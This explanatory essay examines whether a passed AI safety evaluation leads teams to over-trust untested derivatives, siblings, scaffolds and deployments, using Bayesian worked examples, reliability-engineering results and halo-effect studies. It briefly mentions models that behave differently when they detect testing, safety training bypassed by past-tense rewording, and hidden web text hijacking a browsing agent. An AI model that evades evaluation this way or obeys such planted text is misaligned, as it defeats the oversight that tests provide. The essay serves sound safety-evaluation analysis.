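# Does passing a safety evaluation distort judgments about untested systems and components?

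## What counts as a distorted judgment about an untested system?

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause serious harm. Developers usually run the main evaluations shortly before release, but they seldom ship only the model they tested. They also train it further for special jobs, connect it to tools, offer it to new kinds of customer, and build the next model in much the same way. Testing all these systems in full would take a great deal of time and money, so people judge some of them partly by how a related system did. Some of that trust is justified because related systems share a lot. The worry is that people will have more confidence in an untested system than the related system's test supports.

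OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, faced a decision of this kind in May 2025. Its product Operator carries out tasks on the web by looking at pages in a browser, then typing, clicking and scrolling. Operator had been using a model based on GPT-4o. In an addendum to the system card for its newer model o3, OpenAI (2025) announced that Operator would switch to a fine-tuned version of o3 (one trained further on additional data). A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. Both o3 and Operator's layers of protection already had system cards, and OpenAI kept the same approach to protection for the new version, but the combination was new.

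In a simplified version of that choice, a model has passed its evaluations, and a team has fine-tuned a copy to browse the web. Two weeks before launch, somebody asks whether the browsing version needs its own tests. A colleague says no, because it is the same model and the model passed. Whether that is a good answer depends first on what the tests measured.

### What the tests measure

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* defines safety evaluations as measurements of the "safety-relevant capabilities or behaviors" of a model or system. That definition covers several quite different kinds of evaluation.

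A capability is what a system can do when someone tries hard to get it to, so capability tests measure an upper limit. Evaluators typically test the model before it has guardrails, and they may use fine-tuning, carefully written prompts and extra software to get the most out of it. This effort is called elicitation.

A propensity is what a system tends to do unprompted. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, illustrates how this differs from ability with a model that can write malicious code but does so only when a user asks. A coding test would reveal the ability but not the tendency. Developers have measured propensities for years. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a forum post, gives the example of the figures on bias and hallucination (confident false statements) in GPT-4's system card. But the Frontier Model Forum's list of evaluation types has no separate heading for propensities,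 so a developer could work through the list and still have little evidence about what its model does unprompted.

Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections against misuse work. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes these safeguards as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. A common score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. If testers send 200 such requests and the model complies with 6, the rate is 3%.

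The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers repeat safeguard tests when they fine-tune a model further, add a tool, or build the model into a larger system. The browsing version meets all three conditions. So under the industry's own guidance, the model's earlier pass is not enough to show that the browsing version's safeguards work. The same document has no such list of conditions for repeating capability tests.

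### What a clean result establishes

A clean result is an evaluation outcome that shows no unacceptable risk in the system tested. How much it establishes depends on the kind of test.

A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with different help. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. A project called Naptime then put different software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. We can't infer from this one dramatic, old case how wrong tests usually are. A failure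 after skilled people have tried hard is still some evidence that the ability is missing, and Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do.

The gap is wider for propensities. Evaluators sometimes stage a situation in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. Bad behavior there is informative, but good behavior is evidence only about the situations that evaluators thought to stage. It may not even be reliable evidence about those, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes among its priorities tests that still work when a model can tell it is being evaluated.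 Safeguard results are similarly limited to the attacks that testers tried. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

All this matters twice over for an untested relative. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, name three assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe because it did poorly on tests of dangerous abilities:

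1. The evaluators thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
2. The test tasks are good stand-ins, so that a model which fails them could not manage the real dangerous task by another path.
3. The evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

They argue that if a developer cannot justify these, nobody should draw conclusions "beyond the specific tests". A justification that holds for the original model may not hold for the browsing version. Text hidden in a web page can hijack a model that reads it, a risk that a team testing the model without a browser had little reason to consider. If the original failed a stand-in task because it lacked some fact, the browsing version may pass by looking the fact up. Elicitation that was adequate without a browser may also fall short with one. These possibilities don't prove that the browsing version is dangerous, but calling it "the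 same model" ignores the addition of the browser.

### Four kinds of untested system

Siblings and successors are separate models from the same developer, such as a smaller model from the same family or the next generation. They may share training data, methods and staff with the tested model. Evaluators can test an existing sibling at any time, but a successor still in planning can't be tested, so they have to infer its abilities from current models. This requires further assumptions about the order in which abilities appear.

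A derivative model is one made from another model, for example by fine-tuning. Other methods are distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", compression, which shrinks a model so that it takes less computing power to run, and merging, which combines the weights (internal numbers) of two or more models into one. The new Operator model was a derivative of o3, as was the model described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), an early version of o3 optimized for browsing that searched the web over many steps and could also run code. OpenAI tested that model's safety separately before launch. In doing so it also found ways to improve its test methods, and it did more human probing and automated testing before it widened the release. This modestly supports testing derivatives directly, since a team that reuses an old result doesn't learn whether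 the old test suits the new version.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated steps. A system can have other components too, such as filters that screen inputs and outputs. Project Naptime changed the scaffold but kept the same model. A component can also pass its own test and then receive different inputs when it is used in a product.

A system's deployment context is who uses it and with what access, permissions and safeguards. The same model and scaffold might serve vetted biologists in one deployment and anonymous members of the public in another. Developers sometimes assess this context directly. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, has a section on "trust-based access" as well as its own capability tests.

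A real product often belongs to several of these kinds at once. The browsing version has new training, a new scaffold and probably new users. This is easy to miss because one product name covers many versions. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that a single "model" may exist in versions with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards. Someone who says "the model passed" has usually tested only one or a few of them.

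### Belief, care and rules

Spillover occurs when a test of one system changes how people judge another system or how much care they take over it. A clean result for the original can change what people believe about the browsing version. The team thought a serious flaw in the browsing version was fairly likely, but thinks it less likely after seeing the original pass. When people lower their estimate too far, one possible cause is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises judgments on points that nobody examined.

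A clean result can also make people less careful without changing their beliefs about the risk. An engineer might give the same risk estimate before and after the evaluation, but then skim the logs, feeling that the team has done its duty on safety this quarter. Psychologists call it a licensing effect when a past good act or good result makes later careless or bad conduct more likely. Asking the engineer for a probability would not reveal this change.

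A company policy or a law may also excuse a system from testing because a reference model (an assessed or accepted model against which people compare an untested one) met the standard. The result then matters regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The EU's code, which the European Commission offers to developers as a way to demonstrate compliance with its AI Act, contains a rule of this sort. A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model is exempt from some duties, including, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, publishing certain summaries. But use of the exemption still depends partly on the developer's beliefs. A developer may not use it if there are reasonable grounds to think the new model's risk is materially higher, so an overly optimistic team could claim an exemption that a better-informed team would not.

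These mechanisms require different evidence and remedies. A loophole in a policy will remain even if staff become better calibrated, and the skimming engineer may be just as careless under a stricter policy.

### Warranted updates and distortions

Suppose the team puts the chance of a serious flaw in the browsing version at 10% before anyone tests the original model. The original then passes, and the two are related closely enough that the evidence justifies lowering the estimate to 7%. This change of three percentage points is the warranted update, the change in a risk estimate that the evidence justifies. If the team instead says 2%, its estimate has a distortion of five percentage points, which is the gap between the estimate it gives and the one the evidence warrants. These numbers are invented, and the size of a warranted update depends on what the two systems share and how good the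 test was.

A team can also update too little. If it stays at 10%, it ignores relevant evidence, and its estimate is three points too high. Evaluators may then spend scarce weeks on a low-risk variant while a riskier system waits. Developers' own rules count evidence from related models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework as requiring that outside findings on "our models (or similar models)" enter the final assessment. Deciding what counts as similar is hard. The EU code defines a similar model as one "assumed to have" materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools, access and other conditions under which it operates). That assumption can itself be distorted, before anyone estimates a probability.

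The error can also occur earlier, when a person interprets the test result. They may believe that the clean result proved the original model harmless, when it proved something narrower, and then reason sensibly from the original to the browsing version. Their final estimate of the risk will be too low, but a better understanding of how the two systems are related would not correct the error.

The outcome does not settle whether a judgment was distorted. If the true risk were 7%, the browsing version would be fine about 93 times in 100, and each time the team that said 2% would seem right. A team that correctly said 7% would still sometimes see a disaster.

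### Why less testing does not prove a distorted belief

Developers who skip safety tests do not necessarily believe their systems are safe. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and only 9 had one at or before launch. Because the companies may have tested more in private, the count is weak evidence of how much testing took place, and weaker evidence of what anyone at those companies believed.

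Where testing is thin, it can have many ordinary explanations. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a company that delays a release for further tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The British institute, in a description of its methods published under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and chose among them by estimated risk. A model it passed over may have looked less risky than others, but that doesn't mean it looked safe.

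A team that skips safety tests may be acting recklessly or selfishly even if its estimate of the risk is accurate. Suppose a round of tests on the browsing version costs $200,000 and has an even chance of catching a serious flaw if there is one, and an uncaught flaw would do $10 million of damage. Testing is worth the money if the chance of a flaw is above 4%, since 4% of half of $10 million is $200,000. A team with the warranted estimate of 7% would therefore run the tests, while a team with the distorted estimate of 2% would skip them. But if a launch deadline adds $200,000 in delay costs, the break-even point rises to 8%, and the team with the accurate estimate skips the tests too. The same happens without a deadline if the company would bear only half the damage and ignores the rest, which falls on other people.

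Running every test also doesn't show that a team's judgment is sound. A team that is wrongly sure the browsing version is safe may still run every test on it because a policy requires them.

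## How far should one clean result lower the risk estimate for another system?

The warranted fall from 10% to 7% in the browsing example was asserted without a calculation. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, can produce such a figure from four inputs: the chance that the original model had a serious flaw before its test, the share of flaws that the test catches, the chance that a derivative inherits a flaw, and the chance that a derivative of a sound model gains a new one.

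### A worked example

Call the original model A and its derivative B. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose A has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the test catches 80% of flaws and gives no false alarms. If A is flawed, B has a 90% chance of being flawed too, because further training sometimes removes a flaw. If A is sound, further training has a 5% chance of putting a flaw into B.

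Out of 1,000 models like A, about 100 would have a flaw. The test would catch 80 of those, and the other 20 would pass along with all 900 sound models. So 20 of the 920 models that pass would be flawed, which means passing lowers the risk that a model is flawed from 10% to 2.2%.

If each of the 1,000 models has one derivative, the 100 flawed models produce 90 flawed derivatives and the 900 sound models produce 45 flawed ones. B's risk before any testing is therefore 135 in 1,000, or 13.5%. Among the 920 models that passed, the 20 flawed models produce 18 flawed derivatives and the 900 sound models produce 45, so B's risk falls to 63 in 920, or 6.8%.

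A's clean result therefore justifies cutting the risk estimate for B roughly in half. But a team that gives B the same 2.2% as A understates B's risk by a factor of about three, or nearly five percentage points.

In symbols, let *a* be the current chance that A is flawed, *h* the chance that B is flawed if A is, and *g* the chance that B is flawed if A is sound. Then:

risk of B = *g* + *a* × (*h* − *g*)

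After the pass, B's estimated risk is 0.05 + 0.0217 × 0.85, or 6.8%. The test result changes *a* but not *g* or *h*, so each percentage-point drop in A's risk lowers B's by 0.85 percentage points. If B has changed so much that its chance of a flaw no longer depends on whether A had one, *h* equals *g* and A's result doesn't change the risk estimate for B.

The formula assumes that B is no more likely to inherit flaws the test misses than flaws the test catches. That may be wrong, since a flaw buried deeply enough to escape a test might also survive further training. But it matters little here, because even if B inherited every missed flaw, its risk would be 7.1% instead of 6.8%.

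### The floor set by new flaws

Of the 63 flawed derivatives left after testing, 45 came from sound originals. No test of A could have found those flaws, because A never had them. Better tests of A therefore help B less and less:

| Share of A's flaws the test catches | Risk of A after it passes | Risk of B after A passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 6.8% |
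| 95% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% |

A clean result on A cannot lower the risk estimate for B below 5%, however good the test is. Using A's estimate for B also becomes a bigger mistake as the test improves. If the test catches half of all flaws, B is about twice as risky as A, and if it catches 95%, B is about ten times as risky. A developer with excellent evaluations of its main model therefore has even more reason to keep the two estimates separate.

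Running the same imperfect test on B lowers B's risk estimate more than perfecting the test of A does. If the test catches 80% of B's flaws, a pass lowers the estimate from 6.8% to 1.4%. The 1.4% figure is somewhat optimistic, because a test that missed a flaw in A will probably miss the same flaw in B. If the test misses every flaw B inherited from A and catches only 80% of the new ones, a pass still lowers the estimate to 3.1%.

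The floor matters more when a developer makes many derivatives. Suppose A is sound and has twenty derivatives, each with an independent 5% chance of a new flaw. The chance that all twenty are sound is 0.95^20, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one is flawed. If we also account for the chance that A itself is flawed, A's clean result halves the risk for a single derivative but only lowers the risk that something in the family is flawed from 68% to 65%.

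Independence is a strong assumption here. If a team fine-tuned all twenty derivatives on the same data, they might share the same new flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all twenty are flawed and a 95% chance that none is. The expected number of flawed derivatives is one either way, but a developer would prepare differently for one flawed derivative in twenty than for a small chance that all twenty are flawed.

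### What a run without failures establishes

The worked example assumed that the test's quality was known, but evaluators often have only a count, such as zero compliant responses to 300 harmful requests. The usual way to interpret such a count is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after no failures in *n* independent trials. For 300 requests, that is 1%.

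If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 5% when *np* is about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Higher failure rates remain possible, but they would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

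The bound is a ceiling, though, and often a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a hypothetical new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. The paper instead takes the old rate as the expected rate for the new agent, with a 5% chance that the new agent's risk is more than five times as high. After the same 167 patients, the best estimate is 0.022% and the ceiling 0.11%. So a related product's record can add a lot to a small test, but most of the improvement here comes from the judgment that the old agent is a fair guide to the new one.

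The rule of three also covers only the conditions that the trials sampled. If the 300 requests are thirty rewordings each of ten basic requests, and the model treats all rewordings alike, the evaluators have in effect run only ten trials, and the ceiling is 26%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether treating correlated tests as independent makes reliability claims too optimistic.

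Even a result that is accurate on average can hide failures on particular requests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small language models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, running each prompt five times and then, in a separate round, 150 times. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. But of the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in five tries, 16.0% produced at least one in 150, compared with 3.8% for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B. Some of these failures may be labeling errors, since the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers, and one wrong label in 150 is enough to make a safe prompt look like a hidden failure. Still, hidden failures are unsurprising here, because five safe answers to a prompt are compatible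 with a failure rate of up to 45% on that prompt.

The 300 clean trials of A did not test B, so the 1% ceiling applies to B only if B would have responded to the same requests in much the same way, which is uncertain.

### When the strongest version has passed

Developers often want to test only their most capable model and apply its result to the weaker ones. If the strongest version cannot do a dangerous task even with determined help, and it can do everything a weaker version can, then the weaker version cannot do the task either. This amounts to claiming that *g* is zero in the formula above, which would remove the floor.

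A clean result for one system can lower the estimate of another's dangerous capabilities, because systems can sometimes be ranked by ability. A smaller sibling trained on the same data, with the same tools, is unlikely to be better at designing a pathogen, so it makes sense to focus limited testing effort on the strongest version. But the smaller model has to be weaker at the dangerous task itself, and a lower average score doesn't guarantee that. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. A small model of that kind could be weaker than a general model at almost everything except the dangerous task. They also note that improvements made after training have brought some models up to the level of much larger ones, so a version that is weaker at release may not stay weaker.

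The argument also holds only if the strongest version lacked the ability. If evaluators failed to draw it out, a weaker version may have it too, and someone else may find it there.

Propensities have no such order. Being less able to carry out a deception does not make a model less inclined to try one, and a weaker model may be more likely to invent an answer or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. If the models share training methods, a result for the strongest version is still some evidence about the others, but it changes the risk estimate through *h* and *g*, like any other result, and does not set a limit on it.

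Differences in safeguards can make a less capable model more dangerous than a more capable one. Suppose the strongest version of a model knows the answers to 90% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 99% of the time. A smaller version knows only half the answers, but its safety training was less thorough and it refuses 60% of the time. If refusals are unrelated to what each model knows, the strongest version correctly answers 0.9% of the questions and the smaller one 20%. The strongest version passed because of its safeguards, so its result doesn't show that a model with different safeguards is safe.

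A related argument does work for safeguards when the system stays the same and the test is harder than real use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, set out the conditions for this argument in safety-critical control systems. To apply it to a chatbot, suppose the model wrongly complies with 0.1% of plain harmful requests and 2% of disguised ones. A test with equal numbers of each finds a failure rate of 1.05%. If only a tenth of the harmful requests in real use are disguised, the failure rate in use is 0.29%, so the test result is a safe overestimate. This requires the evaluators to have correctly identified which kind of request is harder, and the disguised requests in the test to be as hard as those in use. The model must also be the same, so the argument helps with a new set of users but not with a fine-tuned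 copy.

### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

Reliability engineers have treated the same problem more exactly. A nuclear plant may replace an old safety system, which has a long record, with a new one that its builders believe is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much of the old system's record an assessor may count when judging the new one. Its results are theorems about software in general, so they apply to a particular AI model only if their assumptions hold for that model.

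One way to assess a new system using confidence in an old one is conservative Bayesian inference. This use of it assumes that both systems do the same job in the same environment, and that tests are independent and representative of real use. The assessor doesn't have to supply a full probability distribution, only a few defensible beliefs. For example, the assessor might be 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old. Many different distributions fit those two statements. The method updates all of them on the test results and reports the most pessimistic result.

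Before anyone tests the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is about 11%. The assessor has a 10% doubt about the new system, and nothing they have said rules out that, in those cases, it fails every time. Ten clean tests of the new system bring the worst case down to about 0.5%, and a thousand bring it to just over 0.1%. More clean tests can't bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old system's failure rate was lower than 1 in 1,000. To get a lower figure, the assessor must be able to say more about the old system. If they also have a 50% belief that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests of the new system bring the worst case down to about 0.004%.

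An old system's record can reduce the number of tests its replacement needs. In one example, the assessor knows the old system's reliability in detail and is certain that the new one is no worse. The new system then needs 100,000 clean tests to support a failure rate of about 26 in a million, compared with 175,000 under a standard formula that ignores the old system. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the method requires more than twice as many tests as the standard formula to support a failure rate of about 114 in a million. The comparison is rough, since the standard formula gives a 99% bound and the method gives an expected value, but a modest doubt about the new system can clearly cancel the saving for a cautious assessor.

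Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who is certain that a new system is no worse than an old one. They prove that starting with the old system's distribution of possible failure rates and updating it on the new system's tests is optimistic, even though it seems cautious. If the old system was terrible, the new one could be better and still be mediocre, and mediocre systems can pass tests that terrible ones would fail. Clean tests therefore rule out the bad possibilities more slowly than the assessor expects. In one of their examples, after 100,000 clean tests the worst case is about 26 failures per million demands, while the seemingly cautious method gives about 9.

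Winkler and colleagues similarly centered their expectation for the contrast agent on the old product's rate. The two results do not conflict, because they serve different purposes. A warranted update is a best estimate, so it should use all the relevant information, including the old product's record, while someone who must be sure of staying under a limit needs the worst case.

Later work on self-driving cars found a limit similar to the floor set by new flaws. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022), Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini consider a change to a car, where confidence that the change does no harm is fixed regardless of how safe the old car was. Adding an independent safety monitor might be such a change. They show that as the old car's clean record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the untested new car approaches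 the confidence that the change did no harm, but cannot exceed it. If engineers are 95% sure the change did no harm, even a billion perfect miles in the old car leave the 5% doubt in place. The result can also favor the developer, because a regulator that required only 95% confidence could in theory accept the new car without road tests.

Testing the new system quickly removes that limit. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 1 in 100, the builders aimed for 1 in 1,000, and they are 95% sure that the change did no harm. Under the same formula, 300 clean trials of the new system raise the guaranteed confidence that it meets the requirement from 95% to 99.7%.

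Under weaker assumptions, more favorable evidence about the old system can lower confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues found this when the assessor believes that the new system is probably no worse than the old one, but doesn't assume that this is equally likely however good the old one was. If nine replacements in ten are no worse than their predecessors, the tenth may be the one whose predecessor was superb. A very long clean record suggests that the old system was superb, so a cautious assessor must give that case more weight. In their examples, a hundredfold increase in the old version's clean record reduced the guaranteed confidence in the new one.

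Old evidence also becomes less informative when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers what a car's safe driving in autumn and winter shows about its safety in spring and summer. In the paper's example, an assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous. For that assessor, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper criticizes the common practice of either counting old evidence in full or discarding it.

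All these savings depend on a good argument that the new system is no worse. Salako and colleagues list several such arguments, including fixing known defects, building a replacement by better methods, and adding an independent safety monitor. All of these changes are meant to improve reliability or safety, whereas developers usually fine-tune a model or connect it to tools to make it more useful. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn that a change made to improve a car's performance does not necessarily make the car safer. The browsing version therefore still needs an argument that it is no worse.

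Even a real safety improvement in one part can make the whole system less safe. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that could brake in an emergency. Further training could make the network safer but the car less safe. As an invented example, suppose the network at first causes 100 dangerous situations and the monitor prevents a crash in 90, leaving 10 crashes. After more training, the network causes only 40 dangerous situations, but they are more unusual and the monitor prevents a crash in just 25, leaving 15. The simulated car was primitive, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

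### What to do without the probabilities

One objection is that nobody knows the inheritance probabilities. The 90% and 5% in the worked example were made up, and a precise answer based on made-up inputs may be worse than admitting that we don't know. The engineers have the same difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues write that they know of no case in which anyone has quantified the belief that a replacement is no worse than what it replaces.

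A team that gives B the same risk as A is assuming a 100% chance that B inherits any flaw in A and no chance that it gains a new one. Ranges for these two probabilities are easier to defend. Suppose A's risk after its test is 2.2%, the chance of inheriting a flaw is between 50% and 100%, and the chance of gaining a new one is between 2% and 15%. B's risk is then between 3% and 17%, a wide range but entirely above A's 2.2%.

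The range also shows that the chance of a new flaw is the unknown worth investigating. Raising the inheritance probability from 50% to 100% adds only about one percentage point to B's risk, because A probably has no flaw to pass on. Raising the chance of a new flaw from 2% to 15% adds almost thirteen points. The objection is therefore serious for new flaws but matters little for inheritance. Researchers can measure how often new flaws appear by testing derivatives of models that passed.

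Ranges are also limited because no single set of assumptions is cautious for every purpose. Zhao, Salako and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Assuming that new flaws arise independently is cautious when estimating the chance that at least one of the twenty derivatives is flawed, which comes to 64%. But the same assumption makes the chance of all twenty failing together practically zero, so a cautious estimate of that risk should assume that the derivatives share any new flaw, which gives 5%.

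A cautious estimate of one input can make the final risk estimate too low. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Setting the test's false-alarm rate at the rule of three's upper limit gave a 1.8% chance that she was ill. Using their best estimate of the false-alarm rate gave 5.3%, nearly three times as high.

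So a team has to know which decision it is making before it chooses its worst case. In the earlier cost example, a round of tests on the browsing version was worth $200,000 if the chance of a serious flaw was above 4%. With A at 2.2% after its test, B's risk is above 4% whenever further training introduces a flaw more than 3% of the time, even if B inherits only half of A's flaws. The team can decide to test without knowing exactly how likely B is to inherit a flaw or gain a new one, as long as it is confident that the rate of new flaws is above 3%.

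## Do people extend a good result to things nobody checked?

In the worked example, a team that gave the derivative the same low risk as the original model lowered its estimate too far. To show that real people make this mistake, an experiment must find that a good result for one thing improves people's opinion of another, and it needs an independent measure of how much improvement the evidence warranted. Many experiments find the improvement, but few have such a measure. The participants are mostly students, auditors, restaurant inspectors and social media users, not people who evaluate AI models, so it also matters how closely each setting resembles an AI safety team's.

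### Judging by similarity

In category-based induction, people learn that one member of a category has some property and judge whether other members have it too. Rips (1975), in *Inductive Judgments about Natural Categories*, asked people to imagine an island where every animal of one species had caught a new disease, and to estimate what proportion of each other species had it. Their estimates were higher for species similar to the sick one, and when the sick species was typical of its kind, as a robin is a more typical bird than an ostrich.

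Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990), in *Category-Based Induction*, put this pattern into a formula:

strength of the inference = α × (similarity of the known cases to the new case) + (1 − α) × (how well the known cases cover the category)

α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to direct similarity. The category is the smallest one that contains both the known cases and the new one. Known cases cover a category well if most of its members resemble at least one known case, so people find hippos and hamsters a better basis for a conclusion about all mammals than hippos and rhinos.

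Extending a good result to things nobody checked is mostly sensible. A model's clean result is better evidence about a fine-tuned copy of it than about a next-generation model. A developer that has tested a small model, a large one and a browsing agent also has a better basis for general claims than one that has tested three similar chatbots.

But the formula also predicts a mistake that people do make. They find "robins have this property, so all birds do" more convincing than "robins have this property, so ostriches do", even though the first conclusion can't be true unless the second is. Suppose α is 0.5, robins' coverage of the category of birds is 0.6, and their similarity to ostriches is 0.2. The inference to ostriches then scores 0.4, while the inference to all birds scores 0.6 because ostriches are a small part of the category. A safety team might similarly find "our models are safe"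 better supported than "our model is safe with a browser attached", although the first claim includes the second. That ranking would be a distortion whatever the true risks are, because no set of probabilities could justify it.

Osherson and colleagues chose properties that participants knew little about, so that they could rely only on similarity. Engineers know more than that about their models. In *Expertise and Category-Based Induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) asked landscapers, park maintenance workers and taxonomists about tree diseases. These experts often reasoned about how a disease would spread rather than how similar the trees were. An AI team that asks how browsing could introduce a flaw is reasoning in the same way, and is less likely to be misled by a shared product name.

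### Halos around people and products

In the best-known halo experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Although his mannerisms may have differed between the films, his face was the same in both.

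The students were unaware of this influence. Those who saw the cold film believed that his looks and accent had made them dislike him, when disliking him had made them judge his looks and accent more harshly. So asking engineers whether an earlier pass influenced their view of the browsing version would be a poor way to find out.

Product labels can have a similar effect. In *The "Organic" Path to Obesity?*, Schuldt and Schwarz (2010) described Oreo cookies to students either as ordinary cookies or as made with organic flour and sugar. Both descriptions gave the same calorie count, yet students judged the organic cookies to be lower in calories relative to other brands. In *The "Fair Trade" Effect*, Schuldt, Muller and Schwarz (2012) found that people also judged fair-trade chocolate to be lower in calories.

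The label should not have changed the students' calorie judgments, because organic sugar has as many calories as ordinary sugar and the students could see the calorie count. The result is therefore an unusually clear distortion, but the experiment is a poor model of a safety team because the students were making quick judgments about snacks and lost nothing by being wrong. Both halo experiments also concern several qualities of one person or product. The closest AI equivalent is a team that thinks a model is more honest because it failed to help with a bioweapon. Trusting the browsing version because the original passed also involves a second system.

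### Auditors who already think well of a client

Financial auditors have a job more like a safety team's. They work under time pressure, can't check everything, and look for problems that a client would prefer not to have. Many first assess the risks to the client's business as a whole, then turn to individual accounts. *The halo effect in business risk audits* (O'Donnell and Schultz, 2005) tested whether the overall assessment affects how auditors react to warning signs in the accounts.

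In two laboratory experiments, experienced auditors saw account changes that did not fit what they knew about the client's operations. An invented example is a company whose sales are flat while the amount its customers owe doubles. Auditors who had formed a favorable view of the business were less likely to adjust the account's risk estimate than those with an unfavorable view. Auditors who had carried out the overall assessment were also less likely to adjust it than those who had not. O'Donnell and Schultz conclude that the halo made auditors more tolerant of figures that didn't fit.

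In much the same way, an AI team that knows the original model passed its safety evaluation might attribute a few strange transcripts from the browsing version to chance.

Some of that tolerance could be justified. Suppose a warning sign is three times as likely when an account contains a serious error as when it is sound. By Bayes' rule, an auditor who put the chance of a serious error at 10% before seeing the sign should raise it to 25%, an increase of 15 percentage points. An auditor who had good reason to start at 2% should raise it only to about 6%, an increase of four points. The second auditor is right to adjust less, so the gap between auditors with favorable and unfavorable views is not enough to prove a distortion. The effect of merely carrying out the assessment is harder to justify, at least if both groups had the same facts about the client.

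Later studies of auditors have had mixed results. Wang (2006), in *Effects of Strategic Risk Assessment and Accountability on Audit judgments*, found no strong evidence of the same halo in 40 experienced auditors from two of the Big Four accounting firms, using a different audit case. Making auditors accountable for their judgments didn't have the expected effect on their account risk estimates either. But the study split the 40 auditors into four groups, and even comparing one half with the other would reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate halo. Utami, Kusuma and colleagues (2017), in *Debiasing the halo effect in audit decision*, report that a halo in auditors' risk judgments shrank when people received feedback that explained the right answer, or had to explain the reasoning to themselves.

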